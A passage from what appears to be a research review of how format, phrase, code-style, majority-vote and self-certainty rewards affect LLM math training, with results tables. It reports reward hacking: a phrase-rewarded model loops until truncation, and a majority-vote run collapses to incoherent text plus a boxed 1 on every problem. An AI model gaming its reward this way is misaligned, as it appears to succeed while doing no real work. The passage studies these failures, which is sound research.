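Chang and colleagues did this with GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, asking for the answer after four hash marks. Over 100 steps of training with the correctness reward, the strict score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 11.1% to 75.4%, while the lenient score rose by only 4.6 points. When they reworded the prompt, the untrained model's strict score rose to 54.4%, and training added only 20 points to it instead of 64. The lenient gain, which reflects improvement in the answers themselves, was still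 3.9 points. For the 7B version, the strict score rose by 14 points and the lenient score didn't rise.

They also found that the model had learned a habit of boxing its answers more than a general skill at following format instructions. Before training, the 7B model used the hash marks in 95% of its responses when asked to. After training with boxed answers, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs, nearly always because the model used a box instead.

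Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Training on GSM8K raised its strict score on MATH-500 by 13 points and its lenient score by 3. They reproduced most of the effect without training by strengthening the model's internal features associated with formatting and notation, such as paragraph breaks and mathematical symbols. With longer training, over 2,000 steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8% and the strict score from 5.0% to 40.8%. The answers did get better, but judging by the strict score alone would have made the improvement look more than three times as large.

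The size of the format gain also depends on the test. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) regraded responses from published models that other groups had trained on mathematics. On multiple-choice tests in other subjects, 82% of the gain disappeared when Lyu used a grader that reads answers in the text as well as in the box. On one science test, the gain between the same two sets of responses was 30.6 points with a public grader that reads only the box and 1.0 point with another that also reads the text. But for a 32B model trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.

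On MATH-500 and GSM8K, Lyu found almost no format gain with graders that read only the box, because both the trained and untrained models boxed nearly every answer they stated. Lyu's figure covers only responses that state an answer, so it is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that 60% of responses were boxed before training. Together the two results suggest that Qwen base models rarely put a mathematics answer in the wrong place, and that their format problem is failing to reach an answer. Adding a second grader can't reveal that problem, because the response contains no answer to grade. The same limit may apply to *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026), where five graders agreed to within 1.1 points on mathematics gains of about 30 points. The untrained model in that study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved a suspiciously low 61% to 65% of the problems in 32 attempts.

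### What a format control removes

A format-rewarded run can detect effects that the second grader misses. It measures how much the score rises when the model learns to finish its solutions and box its answers, whether or not they are correct. Subtracting that rise from the gain under a correctness reward gives only a rough estimate of what the correctness signal contributed.

Xin and colleagues report one comparison in enough detail to try the calculation. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, using some randomness in sampling instead of greedy decoding, and recorded the score and the share of responses in the right format. The last column divides the score by that share, which assumes that every correct answer was in the right format.

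| Reward | Score | Right format | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.7 | 87.3% | 71% |
| Format | 70.1 | 96.3% | 73% |
| Correctness | 74.0 | 95.0% | 78% |

The correctness reward gained 12.3 points and the format reward gained 8.4, so subtracting the control removes about two thirds of the gain and leaves 3.9 points. By the decomposition, the correctness run would have gained 5.4 points if it had improved only its format, which leaves 6.9 for better answers. The control removes more because the format run also got slightly more of its readable answers right and learned the format slightly better than the correctness run did. Both estimates are well above zero, though neither is the true contribution of correctness.

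The sampling method also matters. The untrained model scored 61.7% in this test and 50.8% with greedy decoding, perhaps because greedy decoding makes the model more likely to get stuck repeating itself. In the greedy results for the DeepScaleR runs, the format reward's ratio on MATH-500 was 92%, compared with 68% in this test. A researcher who tests with greedy decoding could conclude that correctness hardly matters, when much of the effect of both rewards was to stop the repetition.

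Subtracting a control that rewards both format and length removes more of the gain, but some of the gain it removes may come from better reasoning. Xin and colleagues found that their format-length model wrote more words associated with checking and trying alternatives, especially on hard problems. The gain that remains after subtracting either control could also include things other than reasoning, since a correctness reward favors memorized answers too.

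## Rewarding reasoning phrases and code

A format reward depends only on how a response presents its answer. Researchers have also rewarded the style of the reasoning, without checking whether the answer is right. Most of this work concerns either stock phrases of careful reasoning, such as "let me check", or Python code.

### A reward for stock phrases

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with a "reasoning-pattern reward". They picked 40 common phrases that seemed to signal good reasoning, such as "First I need to" and "We know that", from the responses of a model already trained with the correctness reward. A response earned 0.025 each time it used one of these phrases, up to a total of 1, whether or not its final answer was correct.

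They subtracted a penalty for repetition to keep the model from saying the phrases over and over. In their example code, each phrase counts only once per response, and the penalty depends on how many 20-word sequences occur more than once. A response that contains 12 of the 40 phrases and repeats no 20-word sequence receives a reward of 0.30. The code's list also includes "wait", "alternatively", "not correct" and "therefore".

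The training used PPO, an older algorithm similar to GRPO but with a critic, on 57,000 mathematics problems. The model's best MATH-500 score was 70.21% with the phrase reward, compared with 75.85% with the correctness reward. The gain ratio is 92%, though the reported starting score of about 5% is low enough to inflate it. A 3B version of the model also had similar best scores with the two rewards.

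Accuracy then fell, and Lv and colleagues found that the model had begun to go over the same few steps repeatedly until it reached the 4,096-token limit. In one late response, it had already found the correct answer but was still reasoning when the limit cut it off. The repetition penalty didn't prevent this because the model reworded its thoughts each time.

Researchers call it collapse when test accuracy falls like this while the reward stays high. The design of this reward makes collapse likely because a response earns more by including more phrases, which takes more text, and loses no reward if it never reaches an answer. The length reward of Xin and colleagues, by contrast, turns negative as a response approaches the limit.

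One reason to be careful with the 70.21% is that the phrases came from a model trained with an answer key. That training had already favored some wording that went with right answers, so this control is not entirely free of the correctness signal. The effect is probably small, because forty common phrases carry no information about any particular problem, and Lv and colleagues note that the phrases are also frequent in models they trained with many of the marks reversed. Still, a list drawn from the untrained model, or a list of phrases unrelated to reasoning, would have made a cleaner test.

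The other reason is that comparing peaks makes an unstable run look better than it is. The correctness run levelled off, so stopping it at almost any late step would give a score near its peak. The phrase run's score peaked and then fell. Stopping it at the peak requires repeatedly testing the model on problems with known answers, and the phrase reward was meant to make those answers unnecessary.

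Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had learned most of what it needed in pretraining and reinforcement learning only had to bring out reasoning patterns that lead to correct answers. This fits their result but doesn't explain which change in the model's writing raised the score. Shao and colleagues' work on Python suggests one possibility.

### Python that never runs

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python in 65% of its responses to MATH-500, even though it cannot run the code. The model writes a program and then writes what the program would print, a habit they call code reasoning. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a few lines of Python, gave the output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places, and answered 3√13.

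Whether the habit goes with right answers depends on the model:

| Model before training | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

The 35.0% is probably an error. The paper's introduction gives 28.0%, and only that figure fits the model's overall score, since 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4. The accuracies without code for the last two models come from only 39 and 10 responses. OLMo2-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the Llama models never wrote code.

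Nathan Lambert suggested in Interconnects that the model's habit of writing code came from synthetic training data made with mathematical tools. The model's behavior gives this some support. It stays accurate when the numbers in a familiar problem change, but it stops writing code when the same problem is reworded with a different story.

Training with any of the five rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use code more often. The share of responses containing code rose to around 90% within 15 steps with every reward except the random one, which raised it more slowly to 95.6%. With the correctness reward, the model later returned to prose as its prose reasoning became more accurate, and by step 150 only 47% of its responses contained code.

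### Which problems produced the gain

To find out how much of the improvement came from the switch to code, Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems into four groups, according to whether the model used code or prose before training and which it used afterwards. They then gave each group a partial contribution score:

contribution = (correct answers in the group after training − correct answers in the group before) / (the same difference over all 500 problems)

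Averaged over the five rewards, the problems that switched from prose to code contributed 58.3% of the gain. The average hides large differences, which become clear when the group sizes and accuracies at step 150 are turned into numbers of problems:

| Reward | Code both times | Code to prose | Prose to code | Prose both times | Total gain | Share from prose to code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
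| Correctness | +14 | +32 | +36 | +62 | +144 | 25% |
| Majority vote | +24 | +14 | +68 | +29 | +135 | 50% |
| Incorrect label | +28 | +4 | +71 | +18 | +121 | 59% |
| Format | +21 | −2 | +83 | +8 | +110 | 75% |
| Random | −9 | +7 | +64 | +16 | +78 | 82% |

The switch to code accounts for most of the gain from the format and random rewards, but a quarter of the gain from the correctness reward. About two thirds of the correctness run's gain came from problems that the model ended up solving in prose. The majority-vote run gained almost as many problems as the correctness run, but half of its gain came from the switch to code.

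The contribution score shows where the gain occurred, but not why. The problems that the model first attempted in prose had the most room to improve, because it had solved fewer than 30% of them. Accuracy also rose on those that stayed in prose, where code can't have produced the gain. It went from 28% to 88% with the correctness reward, and even with the random reward it went from 45% to 94%, though on only 33 problems.

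Some of the apparent advantage of Python may come from less repetition, which lets responses reach an end. Shao and colleagues observed that Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves more than Llama 3 and OLMo2 models do, and that responses with code often avoid this. They tried giving a reward of 1 to every response unless it contained a string repeated more than ten times. This reward improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC, while the other models gained very little or got worse.

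### Forcing and forbidding Python

These correlations leave it unclear whether code helps or merely accompanies success, so Shao and colleagues intervened. Their simplest intervention, which involved no training, was to make every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Usual score | With the Python opening | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.4 | +15.0 |
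| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 60.4 | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 22.2 | −19.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 15.2 | −21.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.8 | 8.2 | −28.6 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4 | 18.6 | −2.8 |

One sentence gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about half of the correctness reward's gain. This is roughly the expected size, since the score would rise by 11.5 points if every response used code and the accuracy of code stayed at 60.9%. Llama's losses also make sense, because the sentence makes the model use a style it never uses for these problems.

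For Qwen2.5-7B, however, the opening sentence did something besides elicit code. The model already wrote code 92% of the time with an accuracy of about 40%, so a little more code should have lowered its score very little, but the score fell to 22.2%. The sentence may have had other effects on the Qwen2.5-Math models as well, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.8% with a prompt of meaningless placeholder text, higher than with the Python opening.

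Shao and colleagues also trained with a reward of 1 for any response that contained the string "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was using code in more than 99% of its responses. The two Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they did from the forced opening, while the other models improved little.

The reverse experiment gave an existing reward only if the response did not contain "python". On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this eliminated the format reward's gain, but the correctness and incorrect-label rewards still raised the score. The incorrect-label reward did as well on MATH-500 as it did without this condition, although its gains on AMC and AIME shrank.

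This is the best evidence that the format reward worked through code and that the correctness reward could improve the model without it. It is not quite conclusive, because the ban also pushed the model towards prose, its weaker style. That push was the strongest effect of the combined reward, since 65% of the model's responses contained code at the start. It might have cancelled out a small benefit from the format reward, although the correctness run improved despite the same push.

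Banning code tended to help models that do worse with it. OLMo2-7B-SFT lost accuracy under the plain format and incorrect-label rewards, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, when the ban was added. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the combined reward steered the model away from using code.

General-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also does better in prose than in code, and 93.9% of its average gain across the rewards that changed its style came from problems where it switched from code to prose. In their phrase experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded the same model for phrases like "we can see" and "let us try", which belong to prose. Their prompt was different, but if it also led the untrained model to write code, the phrase reward may have worked partly by moving the model away from code, where it made more mistakes.

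Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Mirage or Method?* that a change of style can't explain everything. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps with several rewards and counted how often the model used code on MATH-500.

| Reward | Responses with code | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 89.1% | 40.8 |
| Correctness | 12.4% | 71.0 |
| Incorrect label | 28.1% | 57.0 |
| Random | 94.2% | 57.5 |
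| Format | 96.7% | 55.3 |

The correctness and incorrect-label runs moved to prose, as in Shao's experiments. But the random and format runs used even more code, the style in which this model is supposed to be weaker, and still gained 16.7 and 14.5 points, so their code must have become more accurate. Before training, at most 46% of the responses with code were correct (40.8/89.1). After training with the format reward, at least 54% were, even assuming every prose response was correct.

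Wu and colleagues also found gains on a set of logic puzzles where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote no code before or after training. The puzzles involve applying newly defined operations, and the model's score rose from 60.4% to 69.2% with random rewards and to 68.8% with a format reward.

In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues present code reasoning as a case study of a behavior that training can amplify. They had already said in the original version that code reasoning was not a complete explanation. Gupta and Joshi also consider the cause of the random-reward gains an open question, with three competing explanations: amplification of Qwen's code reasoning, contamination, and the model's general strength.

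### Habits taught with wrong solutions

If training can strengthen a useful style only when the model already has it, then adding the style to a model that lacks it should make training work better. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, players given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

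They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the game with PPO and a reward for solving it. Both models solved few puzzles at first, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% and Llama about 30%. Qwen had also shown four behaviors more often from the start: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target.

Gandhi and colleagues then briefly fine-tuned Llama on example solutions before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, wrote the examples to display the chosen habits. When the examples included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance after reinforcement learning. Llama did just as well with examples that showed the habits but all reached wrong solutions as it did with correct ones.

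Longer responses alone did not explain the improvement. When the examples contained empty reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length as the real reasoning, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%. The examples with empty reasoning also made Qwen worse, because it stopped using the reasoning patterns it already had.

The habits can also come from ordinary text. Gandhi and colleagues took mathematical web pages, separated those that showed the four habits from those that mostly didn't, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets in the same question-and-answer form. After further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the first set, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning, but it improved only a little after the same amount of pretraining on the second set. Exposure to Qwen's writing cannot explain the difference, because a Qwen model rewrote both sets.

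These experiments show that a model can pick up a useful habit from incorrect solutions and then learn how to use it from an accurate reward. They don't show that correctness is unimportant, because the wrong solutions appeared only in the preparation, and the reinforcement learning that followed used a correctness reward throughout.

When Gandhi and colleagues taught Llama all four habits, the reward strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two, which were less useful in this game. A reward for a fixed list of phrases can't separate useful habits from less useful ones, because it favors each listed phrase equally, even "wait" and "let me check" in a response that has already found the answer. The phrase-rewarded model of Lv and colleagues failed in a similar way.

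### When a style is enough

Rewarding a style can by itself produce a large, quick gain if the model has already learned the style, uses it only some of the time, and answers better when it does. Qwen2.5-Math meets all three conditions for Python. Llama has not learned the style, and Qwen2.5-7B has learned it but tends to do worse with it. Rewarding the word "python" therefore helps Qwen2.5-Math but is useless or harmful for Qwen2.5-7B.

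A style reward can be computed without an answer key during training, but finding a style that suits the model has so far required checked answers. Shao and colleagues learned that Python suited Qwen2.5-Math by grading its responses, and Lv and colleagues took their phrases from a model that had been trained with correctness rewards.

Rewarding a style eventually stops helping, even when the style is well chosen. The reward for "python", like a format reward, provides little training signal once nearly every response earns it. The phrase reward, however, continues to reinforce the style even after using more of it no longer helps.

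Both problems are less serious when the style reward only supplements another signal. Lv and colleagues tried this on open-ended questions, which have no answer key, using a reward model (a network trained on human judgements to score responses). Whenever the reward model gave a response a low score, they added a tenth of the phrase reward. Without the phrase reward, a Qwen2.5-7B trained with a 65% accurate reward model trailed one trained with an 85% accurate reward model by 25 percentage points in head-to-head comparisons (wins minus losses). Adding the phrase reward to the weaker reward model reduced the gap to 8 points, and training did not collapse.

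*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar result in an automated search for reward functions. The top-ranked of 50 candidates counted the steps in the model's reasoning and did not check the answer. It scored slightly higher than the best candidate that checked both the reasoning and the answer. But every candidate was added to three base rewards that already gave a strong correctness signal, so a second check of the answer could add little.

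## Rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer

A majority-vote reward uses the model's most common answer as the label, so unlike choosing a style to reward, it requires no checked answers.

### One vote, step by step

Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times. Seven responses give the same wrong answer, five give the right one, and the other four give four different wrong answers. The training program extracts the final answer from each response and uses the most common one as the label, even if it falls short of a strict majority. Here the label is the wrong answer that appeared seven times, so the seven responses that match it get a reward of 1 and the other nine get 0.

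The mean reward is 7/16, or 0.4375, and the standard deviation is √(7 × 9)/16, about 0.496. The table compares the resulting GRPO advantages with those from the correctness reward.

| Responses | Majority-vote advantage | Correctness advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 7 with the most common wrong answer | +1.13 | −0.67 |
| 5 with the right answer | −0.88 | +1.48 |
| 4 with other wrong answers | −0.88 | −0.67 |

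Twelve of the 16 marks are wrong, and the update makes the right answer less likely. If the model trained on this problem alone, the wrong answer would probably win later votes by growing margins. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training ends with the model always giving its most likely answer, right or wrong.

A wrong label does less damage when the wrong answers are scattered. If the leading wrong answer had three votes, the right one had two, and the other 11 responses each gave a different wrong answer, the label would still be wrong, but only five of the 16 responses would get the wrong reward.

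### When to vote, and on which problems

Shao and colleagues fixed their labels before training. Most other researchers recompute the label from the current model's responses each time a problem comes up. This needs little or no extra sampling, since GRPO already requires a group of responses to each problem. Recomputed labels can improve as the model does, but unlike fixed labels, they also let the model raise its reward by changing its majority answer.

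The training problems can be separate from the test problems, as usual, or they can be the test problems with the answers removed. Training on the test problems makes sense for someone who has a batch of questions to answer and no answer key. But the score then measures how well the model has adapted to those questions, so it isn't comparable with the score of a model trained on other problems.

### TTRL

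In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the test problems themselves using recomputed labels, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 responses to each problem, the most common answer among them becomes the label, and GRPO trains the model on 32 of the responses. They trained a separate copy of the model for each test, with 10 passes through MATH-500 and 80 through the 30 problems of AIME 2024, which amounts to 5,120 responses to each AIME problem.

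| Model | AIME 2024 before | After | MATH-500 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 | 15.8 | 32.7 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 40.2 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 23.3 | 60.5 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 | 24.0 | 55.8 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-8B (without extended thinking) | 26.9 | 46.7 | 82.3 | 89.3 |

The Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models they tried also improved on MATH-500, usually by less.

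These scores are averages over 16 randomly sampled attempts. With greedy decoding, the 1.5B model scored 20.0% on AIME 2024 both before and after training, although the "before" score comes from another group's evaluation. Its higher average on that test may therefore come mostly from answering more consistently.

Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers, for a fairer comparison than the one behind TTRL's gain ratio of 111%. Training with majority-vote answers gave similar results throughout, so the true answers added little on those 500 problems.

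The trained model also did better than its first labels. Before training, its most common answer among 64 was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 problems. A model that learned those labels perfectly, and nothing else, would score 66.4% both on single attempts and by majority vote. After training, the model scored 83.4% on single attempts, and Wilson and colleagues report a maj@64 of 85.2%, which means the majority vote was right on 94 more problems than before training.

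Recomputing the labels probably helped, since better answers produce better labels. But training on one problem also changes the model's answers to others, which may be enough to raise its accuracy above that of its first majority votes. Shao and colleagues' majority-vote run used fixed labels on separate problems, and the same model reached 76.5% on MATH-500.

On AIME 2024, the 7B model's first votes were right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were the same as they would have been with the true answers. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer accounted for only 16.6% of responses. Most wrong responses therefore didn't match the label and correctly got 0, even when the label was also wrong.

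The 92% is only slightly better than a reward that teaches the model nothing could achieve. The untrained model was right on about 13% of its attempts, so a reward of 0 for every response would have matched about 87% of the time. The share of rewarded responses that were right is a more useful measure. Taken together, the published figures suggest it was between half and two thirds, which is still several times the rate among all responses.

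### Early parity and later collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) mainly used recomputed labels on separate problems, which gave the model many more new questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 problems per step, with 32 responses to each. Their algorithm, RLOO, resembles GRPO but compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. They averaged the results over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

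When the model trained on 12,000 MATH problems or on 919 older AIME problems, the majority-vote reward matched the correctness reward's peak scores within statistical uncertainty. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy rose at a similar rate in both runs at first. The majority-vote run peaked at around step 400 to 600, when the model had seen at most slightly more than half of the problems. Its accuracy then fell while the correctness run kept improving.

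Shafayat and colleagues report that the majority-vote run on DAPO reached 75% of the correctness run's final score. The majority-vote run's peak was about double its starting score, so its gain was roughly 60% of the correctness run's gain.

As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the model's divergence from its starting point suddenly rose. By step 1,200, the model was answering every problem with some incoherent text followed by \boxed{1}. This strategy maximizes the majority-vote reward because all 32 responses agree, whatever the problem is. It is also hard to escape, since unanimous groups provide almost no training signal.

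The MATH run collapsed similarly when training continued for more than two passes, so whether it matched the correctness reward depended on when training stopped. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. Wilson and colleagues estimated from the published charts that this model's MATH-500 score rose from 52 to a final 71 with the majority-vote reward and 86.5 with the correctness reward, a gain ratio of 55%. They estimated a ratio of 100% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on MATH.

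Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Stopping early.** They held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with answers, and stopped when accuracy on those problems peaked. The peak came at nearly the same step on every test, so this worked well, but it does require a small answer key.
- **Fixing the labels.** Labels from the untrained model made training much more stable, with comparable performance. Answering 1 to everything no longer pays when each problem has its own fixed label.
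- **Choosing easier problems.** They kept the third of DAPO that the untrained model found easiest, judged either by accuracy or, without an answer key, by the size of the winning vote. The model did not collapse in three passes, and its performance was comparable to that of correctness training on all of DAPO.

The ordinary run started to fail within one pass through DAPO, but the model trained on the easy third didn't collapse in three passes, which is about the same amount of training. Its average reward soon reached about 0.9, leaving few disagreements with the majority answer to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that this prevented collapse, but note that longer training might still cause it.

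However, the model seems to learn less per step from fixed labels than from recomputed ones. At step 20 of their majority-vote run, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's responses with the untrained model's votes. These votes were right on 33% of problems, against 35% for the current model's votes. Yet they produced only 63% of the part of the update that points in the same direction as the correctness update, compared with 98% for the current votes. Fixed labels are safer over a long run, but the runs of Wilson and colleagues lasted only 26 steps, too few to test this.

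Training on a small test set is more stable. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, it settled on an answer to nearly every problem and its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model had nothing left to learn once it answered each problem consistently, whereas with a long supply of new problems it is rewarded for finding one answer that becomes the majority answer to all of them.

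He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO. Runs with up to 128 problems remained stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. TTRL did not collapse on the 500 problems of MATH-500, but it made only 10 passes through them, while the 512-problem DAPO run made about 37 passes through a harder set.

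### Frequent, rare and in-between answers

The majority answer's share of the votes is a rough guide to whether it is correct. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses to each problem and compared how often an answer appeared with how often it was correct. Frequent answers were mostly correct, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between varied widely.

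They explain the pattern with Bayes' rule:

odds that an answer is right = (overall share right / overall share wrong) × (how common this frequency is among right answers / how common it is among wrong ones)

In the middle band, right and wrong answers are about equally likely to have a given frequency. The last ratio is then close to 1, so frequency is almost useless for judging whether an answer is right. On 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, frequency was a fairly reliable guide to correctness for answers that appeared at most 5 or at least 45 times out of 64. The two leading answers in the earlier example had 7 and 5 votes out of 16, equivalent to 28 and 20 out of 64, which puts both well inside the middle band. Yu and colleagues conclude that most of the misleading reward comes from this band.

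They also argue that GRPO makes the problem worse. When only four of 32 responses match the label, each of the four gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.38 each when 28 match. Giving rare successes a large advantage makes sense with an answer key, but here a label that few responses match is doubtful. However, this difference is only per response, since a group with four matches has the same overall weight as one with 28. Still, removing the division by the standard deviation raised TTRL's scores with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500.

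Their full correction, DDRL, first keeps half of the responses. Up to half of the kept responses come from the winning answer, and the rest come from the rarest answers. DDRL then replaces the GRPO advantages with a fixed +1 or −1. After reinforcement learning, it briefly fine-tunes the model on responses that agree with a new vote among 128 responses.

In the 16-response example, the first part would keep four of the seven responses with the majority answer and all four with unique answers. It would drop the five correct responses, so training would no longer penalize them but would still reward the wrong majority answer.

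The table shows average scores on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 as Yu and colleagues added each part.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 45.9 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| With selected responses | 46.1 | 40.0 | 38.7 |
| With fixed advantages as well | 47.0 | 41.5 | 39.7 |
| With final fine-tuning as well | 52.9 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

DDRL gained 7.0 points over TTRL on the first model, 1.3 on the second and 4.5 on the third. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it gained 1.4.

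Only the Llama result gives much support to the idea that the middle band was limiting TTRL. Selecting responses added 3.4 points on Llama but 0.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where the final fine-tuning added 5.9. That fine-tuning took three to five minutes per test and used only responses that agreed with the model's own majority answer. Most of the Qwen model's improvement therefore came from learning its later votes more thoroughly, not from avoiding its doubtful early ones.

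### Other ways to use the votes

Some variants reward more than one answer. EMPO, one of the methods He and colleagues catalogue, gives each response a reward equal to the share of responses that agree with it. In the earlier example, the right responses would get 5/16, or 0.313, just above the group average of 0.305, so training would make them slightly more likely instead of less. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the full distribution of answers, on the grounds that keeping only the most common answer discards information about the rest. Rewarding more than one answer isn't clearly better on average. Wilson and colleagues tested a reward whose expected value is proportional to an answer's frequency, and its update matched the direction of the correctness update slightly less well than the plain vote's did (a cosine of 0.96 instead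 of 1.00).

Other methods are stricter about which votes count. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and adds negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. RESTRAIN penalizes responses when agreement is low. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the majority vote's reliability as varying between problems and depending on the limited number of samples.

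Other methods use evidence beyond a single set of votes. Co-Reward also compares a response with the model's majority answer to a reworded version of the question. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers, which can stop a popular wrong answer from gaining votes in each round. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when right answers start to disappear from the votes. Of these methods, only tool verification uses information from outside the model. The survey notes that, even with safeguards, consensus alone provides "no independent guarantee of correctness".

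### What a match with the correctness reward shows

When a majority-vote run matches a correctness run, the model did not need outside labels for that amount of training on those problems. This does not mean that correctness is irrelevant. The failures are consistent with the vote being a noisy estimate of correctness, because accuracy fell once the model could match the majority answer without solving the problem.

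TTRL also helped less on the hardest problems than on the easiest, presumably because the model's votes are less reliable there. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, and the model gained 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest.

But the same experiment suggests that some of the gain didn't depend on the votes being right. Before training, the model scored 25.9% on the easiest level and 36.3% on the middle one. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and training cut this to 624. The model probably did worse on the easier problems because it failed to stop, rather than because it couldn't do the mathematics. A majority-vote reward helps with this in the same way as a format reward, because a response that never reaches an answer can't match the majority answer.

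## Rewarding self-certainty

Self-certainty is one measure of a model's confidence. The training program computes it using only the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token as it writes. A reward for self-certainty therefore doesn't need final answers that a program can extract and compare, as a majority-vote reward does.

### From probabilities to a reward

The distance from the uniform distribution that self-certainty measures is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities, weighted by the first distribution. It is zero when the two are identical and has no upper limit. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the divergence from the uniform distribution U to the model's distribution p is:

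KL(U ‖ p) = (1/V) × sum over all tokens of ln((1/V) / p(token))

The self-certainty of a response is the average of this quantity over every position in it.

Suppose a vocabulary has four words, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The divergence is ¼ × [ln(0.25/0.7) + 3 × ln(0.25/0.1)], which is ¼ × (−1.03 + 2.75), or about 0.43.

Every word has the same weight in this average, so the score depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to unlikely words. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, the model is almost undecided between two words, yet the divergence is 1.27, three times as high. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, nearly all of them very unlikely at any given point.

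*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which replaces the correctness reward in GRPO with self-certainty. If four responses to a problem have self-certainties of 20, 21, 22 and 25, their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Scores of 21.98, 21.99, 22.00 and 22.03 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

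Two responses almost never have identical self-certainty, so even a group whose answers all agree provides a training signal. The reward also does not depend on whether a response contains an answer.

### Intuitor against the correctness reward

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B for one pass through the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with seven responses to each problem. They tested the models on mathematics, on writing programs that solve competition problems (LiveCodeBench), and on predicting what a short Python function returns (CRUXEval-O).

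| Model and reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B before training | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness | 74.7 | 56.0 | 5.6 | 32.8 |
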